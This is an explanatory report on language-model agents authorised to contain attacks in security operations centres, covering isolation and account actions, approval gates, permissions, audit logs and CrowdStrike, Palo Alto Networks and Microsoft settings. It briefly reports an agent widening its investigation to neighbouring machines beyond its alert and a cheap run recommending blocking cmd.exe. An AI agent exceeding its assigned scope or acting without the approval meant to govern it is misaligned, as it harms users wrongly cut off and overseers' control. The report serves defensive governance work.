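# Language-model agents with authority to contain attacks in live security operations, 2024 to 2026

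## Containment actions and how an agent comes to execute them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its work starts with alerts, which are notices from monitoring tools that activity on a computer, an account or a network looks like an attack. Many alerts have harmless causes, such as an employee signing in from a hotel or an administrator running an unusual script. Axios' *Microsoft injects AI agents into security tools*, a news report of March 2025, cites research by the security company Vectra AI in which some teams saw more than 4,400 alerts a day.

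When analysts conclude that an attack is real, they take response actions, which are changes to live systems meant to stop it. Response actions that keep an attack from spreading are called containment. Most incidents need some form of containment, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST. Containment does harm when an analyst mistakenly cuts off a legitimate user, computer or process, an error called wrongful containment.

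Automatic containment is older than language models. Antivirus software quarantines files without human approval, and NIST advises organisations to consider automating some containment while still letting incident handlers act manually. A language-model agent is software in which a large language model chooses steps and calls tools to complete a task. Between 2024 and 2026, vendors began to sell agents that can execute containment or trigger it. An organisation gives an agent containment authority when it lets the agent's decision cause containment without a person deciding that case.

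### What the common actions interrupt

Six actions make up most of what a SOC does to contain an attack. A "host" is a computer on a network.

| Action | What it interrupts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | The computer's network traffic, except to the security tool that manages it | Release the computer from the tool's console, or run a script on the machine if it no longer responds |
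| Kill a process | One running program | Start the program again; unsaved work is gone |
| Suspend an account | New sign-ins by that user | Re-enable the account, in some set-ups with a password reset |
| End sessions | Sign-ins that are already open, on all the user's devices | Nothing to reverse; the user signs in again |
| Reset a password | Use of the old password | The user gets a new password; the old one stays dead |
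| Block an address | Traffic to and from an internet address or domain | Remove the address from the blocklist |

Publishers label these actions differently, though the effect on a locked-out user is the same. NIST classes disabling a breached account as eradication, and Microsoft calls similar steps remediation. The US research organisation MITRE lists account locking and session termination as eviction in *Evict*, part of its catalogue of defensive techniques.

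Isolation is the most drastic action for a single machine. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, isolating a computer in Defender for Endpoint, the company's security software, disconnects it from the network but keeps its link to the Defender service, so analysts can still monitor it and release it later. On some versions of Windows, analysts can leave Outlook and Teams working so they can talk to the user. Isolating a server that runs Hyper-V, software for hosting virtual machines, also blocks the traffic of every virtual machine on it. *Isolate Endpoints from Network* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, tells responders to establish what a machine does and who uses it before they isolate it. It adds that malicious steps that need no live contact with the attacker may continue on the isolated machine.

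Releasing an isolated computer usually takes a click, but not always. A computer that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) cannot reach the Defender service once isolated. For computers stuck in isolation, *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from the security provider Red Canary, recommends trying a reboot, then copying a release script onto the machine and running it there as an administrator. The script works only on that device and expires after three days. Anyone who treats isolation as reversible when deciding what an agent may do should account for cases in which someone has to go to the computer to release it.

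Account actions have the opposite weakness, in that they can take effect late. When a user signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, the service issues two tokens. An access token opens the application and lasts one hour by default, and a refresh token lets the application get the next access token without making the user sign in again. Ending sessions cancels the refresh token, but an intruder who holds a valid access token can keep using it until it expires. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025) states that nobody can revoke it sooner. Microsoft describes an exception, continuous access evaluation, which lets administrators revoke access tokens for applications that support it. Entra ID also cannot directly cancel session cookies that applications issue themselves. Expel, which detects and contains attacks for its customers, warns that a user may keep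 some access for up to 90 minutes after Expel disables the account.

Responders tend to combine several actions to contain a compromised account. Microsoft tells administrators to disable the user, revoke the refresh tokens and then disable the user's devices. For Active Directory, the identity system that organisations run on their own servers, Microsoft also recommends resetting the password twice, in case an attacker reuses a stolen hash (a scrambled form of the password) before the change reaches every server.

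Blocking an address is the easiest of the six actions to reverse. The template *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* says that either an analyst can delete the entry from the firewall's blocklist or software can delete it through the firewall's programming interface. A block is also the easiest of the six for an attacker to get around. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies describe hosting providers that serve criminals by cycling through addresses, and warn defenders to consider how a block would affect legitimate infrastructure.

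### One suspicious login, from alert to reversal

Suppose an accounts clerk signs in from her office at nine, and twenty minutes later her account records a sign-in from another continent. A detection rule raises an "impossible travel" alert.

An agent that picks up the alert first gathers evidence. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the triage agent in Google's security platform can run searches and refine them as results come back, check domains, web addresses and file fingerprints against threat intelligence, explain command lines, and reconstruct the chain of programs behind an event. For the clerk's login, useful evidence would include her earlier sign-ins, the reputation of the foreign IP address, and what the account did next. A new rule forwarding her mail to an outside address would be strong evidence of a compromised account, while a company VPN that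 routes traffic through that country would suggest the login was legitimate.

The agent then reaches a verdict on whether the alert is a real attack. In Google's product, the verdict is either true positive or false positive and comes with a confidence score, according to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*.

The same verdict can lead to different actions. Ending the clerk's sessions interrupts her for only a minute if the verdict is wrong, but an intruder who knows her password will sign in again. Suspending the account shuts out the intruder but, if the verdict is wrong, stops the clerk from working until somebody re-enables it. For suspension, the template in *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* requires several high-confidence alerts on the same account and, where the organisation keeps a baseline of normal behaviour, activity that departs from it.

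The action must then pass a permission check. According to Microsoft, its identity product checks the role of whoever initiated the action and blocks the action before execution if that role does not allow it. Microsoft offers a permission that covers little more than revoking sessions and advises developers to choose it. However, software acting for a signed-in user can make the same API call with much broader permissions, including one to read and change every user's record.

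The software sends one request that names the user, and the identity service resets a timestamp on the clerk's record, which invalidates every refresh token issued before then. The service returns a success message at once, but revocation may take a few minutes, and the access token may keep working for the rest of its hour. The request also has no effect on external users, who sign in through their own organisations. The success message therefore shows only that the service accepted the request, and someone or something has to check the account's activity again to learn whether the intruder is out.

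To suspend an account in Active Directory, a Microsoft sensor on the domain controller (the server that handles sign-ins) disables it using the server's own highly privileged system account. For an account in Entra ID, an application that Microsoft manages suspends the account. For other identity services, Defender uses credentials that an administrator stored when connecting the service.

The identity system that executes the action logs it, and the action also appears in Defender's audit log. NIST asks responders to preserve the integrity and provenance of such records. When an agent is involved, a reviewer needs the evidence, the verdict and the name of whatever initiated the call, as well as the entry reading "account disabled". Splunk's security software includes an agent for SOC analysts and documents each step of the agent's analysis alongside the alert.

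The last step is reversal. If the clerk calls from her desk and an analyst finds that the foreign address belongs to a new company VPN, the analyst corrects the verdict and reverses the action. MITRE's *Restore Access* names the counterpart to each action, such as unlocking an account, restoring network access or reissuing a credential. At Expel, a disabled user cannot reset her password until someone re-enables the account. The password then needs a manual reset, so the clerk, who has already lost an hour, also has to call the help desk.

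### Three paths to execution

The story above omits how the verdict became a call to the identity service. Products turn verdicts into such calls in three ways, which vendors describe in similar terms.

In a direct tool call, the model itself selects and invokes the response tool, as agents do in Cortex AgentiX, a platform from Palo Alto Networks. Each of these agents can use only the actions assigned to it, within the permissions of the user it works for, and needs that user's explicit approval for sensitive actions.

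With a playbook trigger, the model produces only a verdict, and ordinary automation carries out the response. A fixed playbook is a response sequence written in advance that runs the same way whenever its conditions are met. The software that runs playbooks across security tools is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). The agent's verdict becomes one of the playbook's conditions. In an example from Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases*, a playbook isolates a host if the verdict is malicious and flags the case for review if it is only suspicious. Splunk likewise lets customers attach a playbook that runs after Splunk's agent has processed an alert of a given type.

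On the recommendation path, the model suggests an action and an analyst decides whether to take it. An analyst who accepts the suggestion clicks the button or runs the command under their own account. The "guided responses" in Microsoft's Copilot work this way, and Microsoft says a qualified analyst should review them before any containment.

"Autonomous response" can fairly describe a direct tool call or a playbook trigger, because either can let a model's output change a live system without a person intervening. The term doesn't fit a recommendation, which changes nothing until a person acts on it. An agent has containment authority only when its tool call or playbook trigger takes effect without a person's approval. For example, if a Palo Alto Networks customer must approve each isolation, the agent has no authority to isolate, even though it can call the isolation tool.

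An agent without permission to use the isolation tool can still cause a machine to be isolated, if its verdict is the last condition before a playbook runs. A list of its access rights would show an assistant that only reads data, so an auditor has to read the playbooks too. A model that goes wrong can trigger only the steps someone wrote in the playbook, but those steps can still run on a wrong verdict.

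Marketing material can call a SOC "autonomous" even when a human still decides on containment. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* uses the term for a SOC where agents gather evidence, run analyses and deliver a verdict, but a human makes the final decision.

The assistants that vendors sold in 2024 mostly recommended actions instead of executing them. Microsoft made Security Copilot widely available that year. Vasu Jakkal, a Microsoft corporate vice-president of security, told Axios in March 2025 that it had been "more like question-answer" and that customers kept asking for it to get the job done in one click. By then many established vendors had released assistants, but Axios counted only a small group whose agents could act autonomously. Microsoft was about to preview eleven agents, six of its own and five from partners. The article's examples of their tasks are sorting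 phishing reports and drafting breach notifications, which are not containment actions.

### Four kinds of control

An approval gate holds a proposed action until a person accepts or rejects it. Some gates depend on the action. Splunk lets customers mark each response action "Automatic run" or "Approval required", and ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a supervised mode that administrators set when they add a tool to an agent. Other gates depend on the target, as when a playbook isolates a workstation immediately but emails someone for permission before touching a server. A gate can also depend on the verdict, so that actions proceed in clear cases and wait in doubtful ones. The gate's designer also has to name the approver. A user chatting with an agent is available to approve its actions, but an alert at three in the morning needs someone on shift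 and a rule for what happens if nobody answers.

A confidence threshold lets an action go ahead only when the system's confidence is high enough, but systems measure confidence in different ways. Microsoft sets the threshold at 99% or higher for automatic attack disruption, a Defender feature that contains attacks in progress. It defines this figure as the precision of its detectors, measured on real production data, so at exactly 99%, one detection in a hundred would be a false alarm. When a language model scores its confidence in its own verdicts, a score of 99 doesn't guarantee that those verdicts are right 99 times in 100, so a SOC has to compare scores with outcomes before relying on them.

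An agent's action scope is the list of actions it may cause and the systems or accounts they may affect. Expel's automatic account suspension, for example, does not work on administrators' accounts, and Splunk provides an exception list. Microsoft lets customers exempt particular users, devices and addresses from attack disruption but advises against it, because an attacker can make use of anything that is exempt. Exempting an administrator's account involves a trade-off, because suspending it by mistake would do the organisation the most harm, but it is also the account an intruder most wants.

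With review afterwards, the agent acts first and a person checks the action later, with the power to undo it. This can shorten a wrongful containment but cannot prevent one, so its value depends on how soon the person checks. Setting a time limit on the containment also helps. NIST suggests considering how long a containment measure will last when choosing it, and gives as examples an emergency workaround to be removed within hours and a temporary one to be removed within two weeks.

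### Whose identity and permissions the agent uses

Every call to a security tool runs under an identity whose permissions limit what the call can do. In Microsoft's Security Copilot, an agent can either run on an existing user's account and inherit that person's access, or have its own identity, an option Microsoft currently limits to agents it built.

Borrowing a user's account is simple and limits the agent to what that user is allowed to do. Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant role based access control* gives the example of a user who lacks permission to isolate a computer and so cannot get an agent to do it either. But if the user is a senior administrator, the agent inherits far more permissions than its task requires. Agents that start automatically have no user whose account they can borrow. ServiceNow runs these agents in a system session and restricts the roles available to them,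 which it calls role masking.

Giving an agent its own identity lets an administrator grant it only the access it needs and makes its actions easier to find in a log. In the version Microsoft describes, the identity has no password or key. It relies on a template, the "blueprint", which obtains access tokens for every agent of that kind. Each identity can also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. When an agent acts for a user, the token records the user as its subject and the agent as the actor. An administrator can disable all agents from one blueprint at once, which is useful when they share a design fault.

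The component that executes the action often runs under a third identity with more privileges than the other two. The sensor that disables an Active Directory account runs with the domain controller's system rights, regardless of who requested the action. When an agent uses a playbook, the automation platform connects to the security tool with its own stored credentials. In such designs, the check on who may request an action is the only real limit, because the executing component could do much more.

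### Four questions for any reported case

Reports that an agent "stopped an attack" seldom specify which path led to the action. Readers can usually identify the path by asking what made the decision, what executed it, who could have stopped it, and which systems it applied to.

Microsoft's account of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, shows how Defender contains a compromised computer. A user opened a malicious file, and a legitimate Windows program then fetched more malicious code from the attacker's server. Defender raised its first alerts at 09:23:20, chose to isolate the computer at 09:25:02, started the isolation playbook at 09:25:16, and had the computer off the network at 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first alerts.

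Automatic attack disruption made the decision to isolate the computer. Microsoft describes its models as an ensemble of graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models that the company trained for detection. This automated machine learning can fairly be called "autonomous", but it is not an agent in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools. A playbook then performed the same isolation an analyst would start by hand, without needing approval from anyone at QNET. The security team could have exempted the computer beforehand and could release it afterwards, and a built-in timer would have released it eventually. The action affected a single workstation, the only type of machine on which Microsoft supported the feature at the time.

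Reaching the decision took 102 of the 128 seconds, and isolating the machine took 12. An approval gate would have added however long an analyst needed to notice the request, read it and answer. Microsoft argues that this delay could have let the attacker steal credentials and establish persistent access to the machine. That is a vendor's estimate of something that did not happen, but it is plausible because malicious code was already running on the computer.

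## Setting approval and action limits in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks products

A customer of CrowdStrike or Palo Alto Networks can let a language-model agent isolate a computer without a person approving the case. Neither company's agents are set up to do this by default, so the customer has to change settings first. CrowdStrike customers mostly grant containment authority by building a workflow that turns verdicts into actions. Palo Alto Networks customers can grant it one action at a time by removing a mark that makes agents wait for approval.

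### How CrowdStrike moved from triage to response

CrowdStrike's main product is Falcon, a security platform that relies on monitoring software installed on each of a customer's computers. In 2023 the company announced Charlotte AI, its name for the language-model features in Falcon.

CrowdStrike released Detection Triage in February 2025. At launch, CrowdStrike (2025) said the feature prioritizes each new alert from a computer, classifies it as a true or false positive and recommends a course of action. It does not isolate anything. A customer who wanted true positives to trigger isolation had to build a playbook for that in Falcon Fusion, CrowdStrike's SOAR software.

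In April, CrowdStrike (2025) announced two more features. Agentic Response is an investigation aid that suggests and answers questions to help an analyst find the cause of an incident or trace how an attacker moved between machines. Agentic Workflows is more relevant to containment because it lets a customer insert a language model into a Fusion workflow. In CrowdStrike's example, the workflow takes the triage result and determines whether company policy calls for containing the device. A customer who builds this can end up relying on models to judge both whether the attack is real and whether isolation is the right response.

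In November 2025 CrowdStrike combined its workflows and agents into Charlotte Agentic SOAR, which includes AgentWorks, a tool for building agents from plain-language descriptions. What a customer can automate depends on the version it buys. According to CrowdStrike's *Charlotte Agentic SOAR Pricing*, the Essentials version leaves out the triage agent and keeps workflows within Falcon, while the full version includes the agent and connects to other vendors' tools.

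In September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) previewed a single workspace in which a team sets each workflow's triggers, data, conditions, agents and actions, and chooses which actions need approval. It also previewed investigations in which one agent directs several specialist agents until they converge on a verdict, then clears the alert or escalates it to a person. Customers can now also connect outside agents to Falcon's tools, so an audit of who or what can act in Falcon has to cover agents CrowdStrike did not build.

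In late 2026, CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* product page still stated that Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default and that its prebuilt agents produce only information, summaries and recommendations. The same page advertises an agent that "reasons, decides, and acts at machine speed", but customers have to configure an agent to act this way.

CrowdStrike writes on that page that any action affecting a customer's environment requires "explicit configuration and approval by an authorized member of the security team". This approval must refer to the set-up rather than to each isolation, because CrowdStrike also states that customers can set actions to run autonomously. Once someone has approved the set-up, individual isolations may go ahead without anyone looking at them.

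### Building a workflow that isolates a host

A company that wants Falcon to isolate a workstation when an agent concludes that an alert is a real attack needs a workflow with a trigger, an agent, a condition and an action. It can also add an approval gate before the action. In *Initial Experiences with CrowdStrike Agents in AgentWorks*, a practitioner, Yovanovich, describes several weeks of testing a similar workflow. An agent triaged alerts, and the workflow wrote the agent's verdict to a ticket, then closed or escalated the case. His workflow never isolated a machine, but an isolation workflow would use the same parts up to the last step.

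The trigger determines which alerts start the workflow. It limits both cost and the scope of action, because an alert that doesn't start the workflow cannot lead to an isolation. Yovanovich advises restricting it to the alert types and severities where a verdict would change what happens next. When a customer creates a workflow from an agent, AgentWorks can set the trigger itself, apparently based on the agent's name. With identical instructions, an agent called "Test Agent A" got a workflow that ran on demand, while one with "endpoint detection" and "triage" in its name got one that started on endpoint alerts. Anyone building an isolation workflow should therefore check the trigger before switching the workflow on.

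The customer writes the agent's instructions, picks its model and lists the tools it may use. The main decision is whether to include isolation in that list. If it is included, the model can call the isolation tool directly, and the customer can require approval for the call. If not, the agent returns a verdict and the workflow carries out the isolation. Yovanovich recommends leaving isolation to the workflow because the result is repeatable, the reason for each action is easy to find, and a team can turn on automation for one environment at a time.

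The condition tests customer-defined fields in the agent's answer, such as verdict and confidence. Those two fields alone are not enough to justify isolating a computer. In one of Yovanovich's tests, the agent returned "True Positive" with a confidence of 95 for an unwanted web browser. The verdict was right, but a colleague had earlier closed the same kind of alert as real but low-priority, and the agent recommended removing the mechanism that kept the program coming back. A rule that isolated every true positive above 90 would have taken that computer off the network for a minor problem. The condition should also test the kind of threat the agent found or the remedy it recommends, and an empty or unreadable answer should go to a person.

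The action step then isolates the computer. Taking the computer's identifier from the original alert is safer than taking it from the agent's answer, because an agent may look beyond the machine that raised the alert. In Yovanovich's most expensive run, the agent widened its own search to include two neighbouring machines. He was also running one agent across many separate customer environments, where keeping each customer's data apart depended on the model doing so every time. It did whenever he checked, but he would not rely on that across hundreds of environments.

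#### The approval gate

Fusion has had an approval step since before CrowdStrike sold agents. CrowdStrike (2023) introduced the "Request Human Input" step with an example in which a chief information officer does not want executives' devices isolated automatically. If a device has a "VIP" tag, the workflow pauses and sends the approvers a Slack message with a link and evidence such as the command line and the file's reputation. "Approve" isolates the device, and "Decline" leaves it connected and adds a comment to the alert. "Escalate" passes the decision to a more senior analyst, who has less time and can only approve or decline.

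The example gives the approver 50 minutes, which now looks slow for an attack that is spreading. CrowdStrike puts the average breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another, at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company also doesn't state what the workflow does if the approver doesn't respond in time. Whoever builds the workflow has to find out, because the device will either stay connected or be disconnected without approval.

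Approval works differently when the agent can call the isolation tool itself. According to CrowdStrike's *AgentWorks*, a reference for developers who call these agents from other software, a run that needs approval pauses in a state named "waiting_for_tool_approval". The calling software can read that state but cannot grant the approval. This limit is useful because an agent that starts another agent through this interface can't approve the other agent's actions there.

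#### Logs, stopping and credit limits

The workflow's execution log stores the approver's answer. A separate record, called a trace, stores the agent's steps, including the content and cost of its calls to the model. Yovanovich found that Falcon's event search links each workflow run to its trace, which helps a reviewer find the reasoning behind a host's isolation. However, searches through the developer interface cover only the past 90 days. A team that might have to explain an isolation later should save the trace at the time of the isolation.

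CrowdStrike says analysts can stop an agent in the middle of a task. It does not say whether stopping the agent undoes actions it has already taken, so a team should assume that an isolated computer stays isolated until someone releases it. In the design Yovanovich recommends, stopping the agent helps only before it returns its verdict, and after that the team has to stop the workflow instead.

CrowdStrike charges for agents' work in credits. Customers can cap the credits that each agent and workflow may use, which prevents runaway investigations. One of Yovanovich's runs made 24 tool calls in almost ten minutes, used all 12 credits in the pool and failed without a verdict. The cap was less exact at small values. With a limit of 0.5 credits, a run used a full credit before the platform stopped it. The agent had started several tools at once, though Yovanovich thinks rounding may also explain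 the difference.

A low cap can also make the verdict worse. Yovanovich ran the same alert at different costs. In the thorough runs, the agent identified the flagged file as cmd.exe, a standard part of Windows, and warned against blocking it. In a run that cost 0.52 credits, it recommended blocking the file, which would have broken cmd.exe on every machine in the customer's environment. A team that lowers the cap to save money therefore needs to retest the verdicts. It also needs a plan for running out of credits, because an isolation rule that depends on a verdict does nothing when no verdict arrives. At the rates Yovanovich saw, the free allowance of 50 credits a month covers between 20 and 200 alerts.

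#### Changing an agent that is already in use

Corrections to an agent may never reach the workflow that uses it. When Yovanovich changed the format of an agent's input or output and published the change, workflows already using the agent stayed on the previous version permanently. Later edits to the instructions or tools did not reach them, and nothing on the screen showed this. He confirmed this by telling the agent to include a marker phrase in its summaries. The phrase appeared in a new workflow's output but not in the old one's.

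This is a nuisance in ticketing, but a team that rewrites an agent's instructions after a wrongful containment could keep running the ones that caused it. Yovanovich recommends settling the format before connecting the agent to a workflow, and building a new workflow if the format changes later. The trace shows which version ran.

### What "over 98% accuracy" measures

CrowdStrike advertises "over 98%" decision accuracy for Detection Triage. The figure is the share of alerts on which the agent made the same triage decision as analysts at Falcon Complete, the company's managed detection and response service. In February 2025 CrowdStrike called it an "agreement rate", which is more exact.

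Agreement with analysts on triage is a poor guide to how often automatic isolation would be right. Suppose, hypothetically, that analysts judge 50 of 1,000 alerts to be real attacks and the agent agrees with them on 980 alerts, or 98%. If the other 20 are harmless alerts that the agent labels as attacks, it flags 70 alerts and is wrong about 29% of them. A workflow that isolated a different computer for each flagged alert would cut off 20 legitimate machines. If the 20 are instead attacks that the agent labels as harmless, it misses 40% of the real ones. CrowdStrike does not publish how many alerts it compared or how the disagreements divided between these two kinds of error, which a customer would need to know to rule out either case.

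The comparison also treats the analysts' decisions as correct. CrowdStrike trained Charlotte AI on millions of real triage decisions and developed Detection Triage with the Falcon Complete team, so the agent may share some of that team's mistakes, which would count as successes in the agreement rate. The rate does not apply to an agent that a customer builds in AgentWorks, with its own instructions, model and credit cap.

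A correct verdict does not settle whether to isolate a machine, as the unwanted browser showed. To learn how reliable its containment is, a customer has to compare the isolations its own workflow proposes with those its analysts would have ordered, and count how many match.

### Which actions need approval in Cortex AgentiX

Palo Alto Networks introduced Cortex AgentiX in October 2025. CRN's news report *Palo Alto Networks Unveils AgentiX Automation Platform* describes it as the next generation of the company's SOAR product. The older product ran playbooks, whereas AgentiX turns playbooks, scripts and commands into "actions" that an agent can choose and combine.

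The launch announcement, which GulfTech News reprinted, described an Endpoint Investigation Agent that could contain hosts across every major endpoint security product, and a Network Security Agent that would orchestrate threat response across firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and other makers. The documentation supports the first description but gives the Network Security Agent a more limited role. In Palo Alto Networks' *Manage Cortex AgentiX agents*, that agent checks firewalls for faults such as expired certificates and risky rules, searches logs for threats, and automates or guides the clean-up.

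The documentation also says that the IT agent contains threats on computers and networks and that the Email Investigation agent contains threats that arrive by email, though neither name suggests containment. To find out which agents can isolate a computer, an administrator has to open each agent in the Agentic Assistant Hub, which lists the agent's actions and shows which are enabled.

The same kinds of agent work inside Cortex XSIAM, Palo Alto Networks' platform for SOCs. According to *Manage actions*, part of the 2026 XSIAM documentation, the company supplies more than 50 ready-made "system actions". It marks those that "affect system reality" as sensitive, which means they require a user's approval. The company gives isolating an endpoint and revoking a user's access as examples of operations that need this protection. *Architecting Autonomous SecOps*, a post on the company's community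 site, adds deleting firewall rules.

Palo Alto Networks does not publish a full list of the actions it marks as sensitive. Resetting a password and blocking an address seem to meet the same test, but a customer should check. This takes a few minutes in the Hub, which can filter actions by whether they are marked sensitive.

#### Removing the mark

Palo Alto Networks' security documentation states that sensitive actions never run automatically, but this holds only while an action is marked as sensitive. The company's *Manage agents* explains that an authorised user can remove the mark in the Hub by opening the menu on the action's card and selecting "Mark as non-sensitive". Agents can then use the action without human approval, so changing this one setting for isolation gives them containment authority.

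The documentation describes the mark as a property of the action and mentions no way to vary it by target. An organisation that wants agents to isolate laptops freely but ask before isolating servers would need another method, such as a playbook that checks the type of machine first. A customer who wants no agent to isolate anything can disable the action.

Custom actions don't require approval by default. Users decide whether to mark a script or command as sensitive when they register it as an action. A script that isolates a computer could therefore run without approval even though the vendor's own isolation action requires it. A review of agents' authority has to include what each custom script does.

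A user's role determines whether they can change these settings. Account and instance administrators have full control by default. For other users, the "Manage actions" permission covers creating and updating actions, while "Agents admin" covers all actions and agents, including switching system actions on and off. The documentation does not specify which permission is needed to remove the mark from a system action. In its examples by job, Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex Agentic Assistant Agents* assigns "Manage actions" to security engineers and advises that analysts don't need it. Following that advice prevents analysts from removing the approval requirement when they are busy.

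#### Agents that a user starts

Palo Alto Networks customers must first enable the Agentic Assistant, the chat where users give agents instructions. *Agentic AI in Cortex XSIAM* explains that customers have a simpler assistant by default, which recommends responses such as running a playbook.

In the chat, an agent turns a request into a plan, which the user can open and read, and asks for approval before taking a sensitive action. The user's own permissions still apply, even if a ready-made agent includes actions that exceed them. Palo Alto Networks' *Use Cortex Agentic Assistant chat in an investigation* suggests writing specific prompts, such as one asking the agent to investigate an issue and isolate any affected hosts on which malware has been identified. The agent then determines which hosts match, so the person approving should check the names of the machines. The company warns that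 plans may contain errors.

The audit log records who started an action, what it was and when, but not the text of the prompt. A reviewer can therefore see that an analyst's agent isolated a server, but not what the analyst had asked for. Any action that takes longer than five minutes ends in an error.

#### Agents that a rule starts

Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex AgentiX* markets agents that start by themselves as an ordinary part of the product, saying that customers can prompt an agent or "trigger it autonomously". In XSIAM, however, autonomous triggering is a preview feature that the company switches on only at a customer's request, according to its *Agentic Response (Preview)*. An automation rule starts an agent when an alert meets certain conditions, and the agent works without further input until it needs approval for a sensitive action. CrowdStrike's Agentic Response has the same name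 but a different function.

According to Palo Alto Networks' *Create an automation rule*, the user chooses the conditions, selects an agent that is open to all users, writes or picks a prompt, and tests it. If the prompt leads the agent to act in another company's system during the test, the action actually takes place there, and the documentation recommends editing the sample data to avoid this. Testing an isolation prompt on an old alert could therefore cut off a working computer, at least where the customer has removed the mark.

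Only the first matching rule runs, and it runs only when the alert first arrives, so an alert that becomes more serious an hour later will not start the agent. Most low-severity alerts never start the agent.

When the agent reaches a sensitive action, it pauses and creates a task in the case's Resolution Center, where analysts see pending work. The request also appears, with the agent's plan and reasoning, in a conversation that everyone working on the alert can open. Analysts need the "Interact with agents" permission to answer it there, and the company recommends that permission for all roles, including the most junior analysts. The documentation doesn't describe a time limit or a substitute approver, so an isolation request that arrives at night may wait until morning.

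In a chat, the user's permissions apply. For automated runs, the company states that the system performs the actions, and that the limits come from the connected security tools rather than from the access of whoever triggered the case. The documentation does not make clear whether a junior analyst without isolation rights could approve an isolation in such a run. A customer can test this with a junior account and a spare computer, and should do so before giving every analyst the permission.

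#### Playbooks outside the sensitive mark

A language model can also affect containment in Palo Alto Networks products without acting as an agent. The company describes playbooks with an embedded AI task, in which a model's decision, such as whether the risk is high, determines which branch the playbook follows. If the high-risk branch isolates a computer, the model's answer has caused containment through a playbook trigger. The sensitive mark governs what agents may execute, so anyone writing such a playbook should add an approval step rather than assume that the mark requires one.

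Palo Alto Networks writes and updates response sequences that it calls "autonomous playbooks", and its *Autonomous playbooks* states that new ones appear in customers' systems automatically. The company's *Unveiling Autonomous Playbooks* describes a view that flags which playbook actions need a person's approval and where a policy may exclude certain machines or accounts. Customers should check this view from time to time, since the set of automatic responses can grow without any change on their side.

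### Defaults and open points

The last column lists questions that the companies' public material discussed above does not answer. A customer can ask the vendor or test the product.

| Action | Default | Who can change it | Where the approval appears | What is undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike: a workflow isolates a host on an agent's verdict | Off until the customer builds the workflow | Authorised members of the security team | A notification with a link, in Slack in the 2023 example | What happens when the time limit expires |
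| CrowdStrike: an agent isolates a host with its own tool | Off; prebuilt agents only inform and recommend | Authorised members of the security team, in AgentWorks | The run pauses; calling software cannot approve it | Which screen shows the request, and whether stopping the agent reverses anything |
| Palo Alto Networks: an agent in a chat isolates an endpoint or revokes a user's access | Needs approval | Administrators, and users with rights over actions | In the chat | Which permission removes the mark from a system action |
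| Palo Alto Networks: an agent started by a rule does the same | Feature off; once on, needs approval | The company enables the preview; the rights over the mark are the same as in a chat | Resolution Center and the shared conversation | Whether approvers need isolation rights themselves, and how long a request waits |
| Palo Alto Networks: an agent deletes a firewall rule | Needs approval, according to the community post | Administrators, and users with rights over actions | Same places as for isolation | The full list of actions marked as sensitive |
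| Palo Alto Networks: an agent runs a customer's own script | Whatever the script's registrant chose | Users with the "Manage actions" permission | Same places, if the action is marked | Whether a sensitive command inside an unmarked script still pauses |

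## What Microsoft and Google agents may do, and what fixed automation does

Microsoft and Google both sell agents that reach a verdict on an alert by themselves. Neither company's documentation describes a tool that lets these agents isolate a computer or suspend an account, so other software must contain the attack. In Microsoft's products, this is usually a detection system that works separately from the agents. In Google's, it is a playbook, which a customer can set to isolate a computer as soon as the agent returns its verdict.

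### Microsoft's agents classify alerts

Security Copilot, the assistant Microsoft sold in 2024, gives analysts recommendations called guided responses. Microsoft groups them into triage, containment, investigation and remediation, and each recommendation includes a reason. Administrators can upload their own response guidelines, so a hospital could have Copilot recommend phoning the ward before anyone isolates a computer there. An answer can take several minutes when demand is high, which makes guided responses poorly suited to an attack that is already spreading.

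In March 2025 Microsoft announced agents that complete a task without an analyst directing each step. The Phishing Triage Agent was the closest to live response. It determines whether an email reported by an employee is a real phishing attack, according to CRN's *Microsoft Debuts Security Copilot Agents*. The agent entered public preview that August (cristinadagamah, *Announcing Public Preview*, Microsoft Defender blog, 2025). In March 2026 Microsoft extended it to some identity and cloud alerts, renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent, and launched a separate Security Analyst Agent.

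| Tool | What it may change | Permissions Microsoft lists |
|---|---|---|
| Guided responses | Nothing until an analyst acts | Access to Security Copilot; the action itself needs the analyst's own rights |
| Security Alert Triage Agent, for reported emails | The alert's classification, status and assignee, and a tag on the incident | Read access to Copilot, security data, and the content and metadata of emails; "Alerts (manage)" |
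| Security Alert Triage Agent, for identity and cloud alerts (preview) | The same | Read access to Copilot and security data; "Alerts (manage)" |
| Security Analyst Agent | Nothing, as Microsoft describes it; it reports findings | None in the launch post |

"Alerts (manage)" is the only permission in the table that goes beyond reading. The triage agent can read a phishing email, but the table lists no permission to delete the email, isolate a device or suspend an account. Microsoft's guide to deploying the original phishing agent lists the same five permissions, so extending the agent to new kinds of alert did not expand what it may do to a live system.

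According to Microsoft's documentation, when a supported alert arrives, the agent assigns it to itself, tags the incident (a group of related alerts) and investigates. If the agent classifies the alert as a false positive, it closes the alert. If it classifies the alert as a true positive, meaning a real attack, it leaves the incident open for an analyst.

This agent would not investigate the "impossible travel" alert set off by the accounts clerk's login. It covers three kinds of identity alert: a password spray (an attacker trying common passwords on many accounts), an account compromised after such an attack, and a suspicious inbox rule. In the clerk's case, it would start only if Defender raised an alert about a rule forwarding the clerk's mail to an outside address. Even if the agent reached the correct verdict, the intruder would keep access until an analyst or another system suspended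 the account.

This agent's main risk is therefore a missed attack. When it labels a real attack a false positive, it also closes the alert, so analysts who work through open alerts may never see it. Microsoft advises customers to review the agent's classifications, particularly in the first weeks. A SOC doing so should sample both the alerts the agent closed and those it left open.

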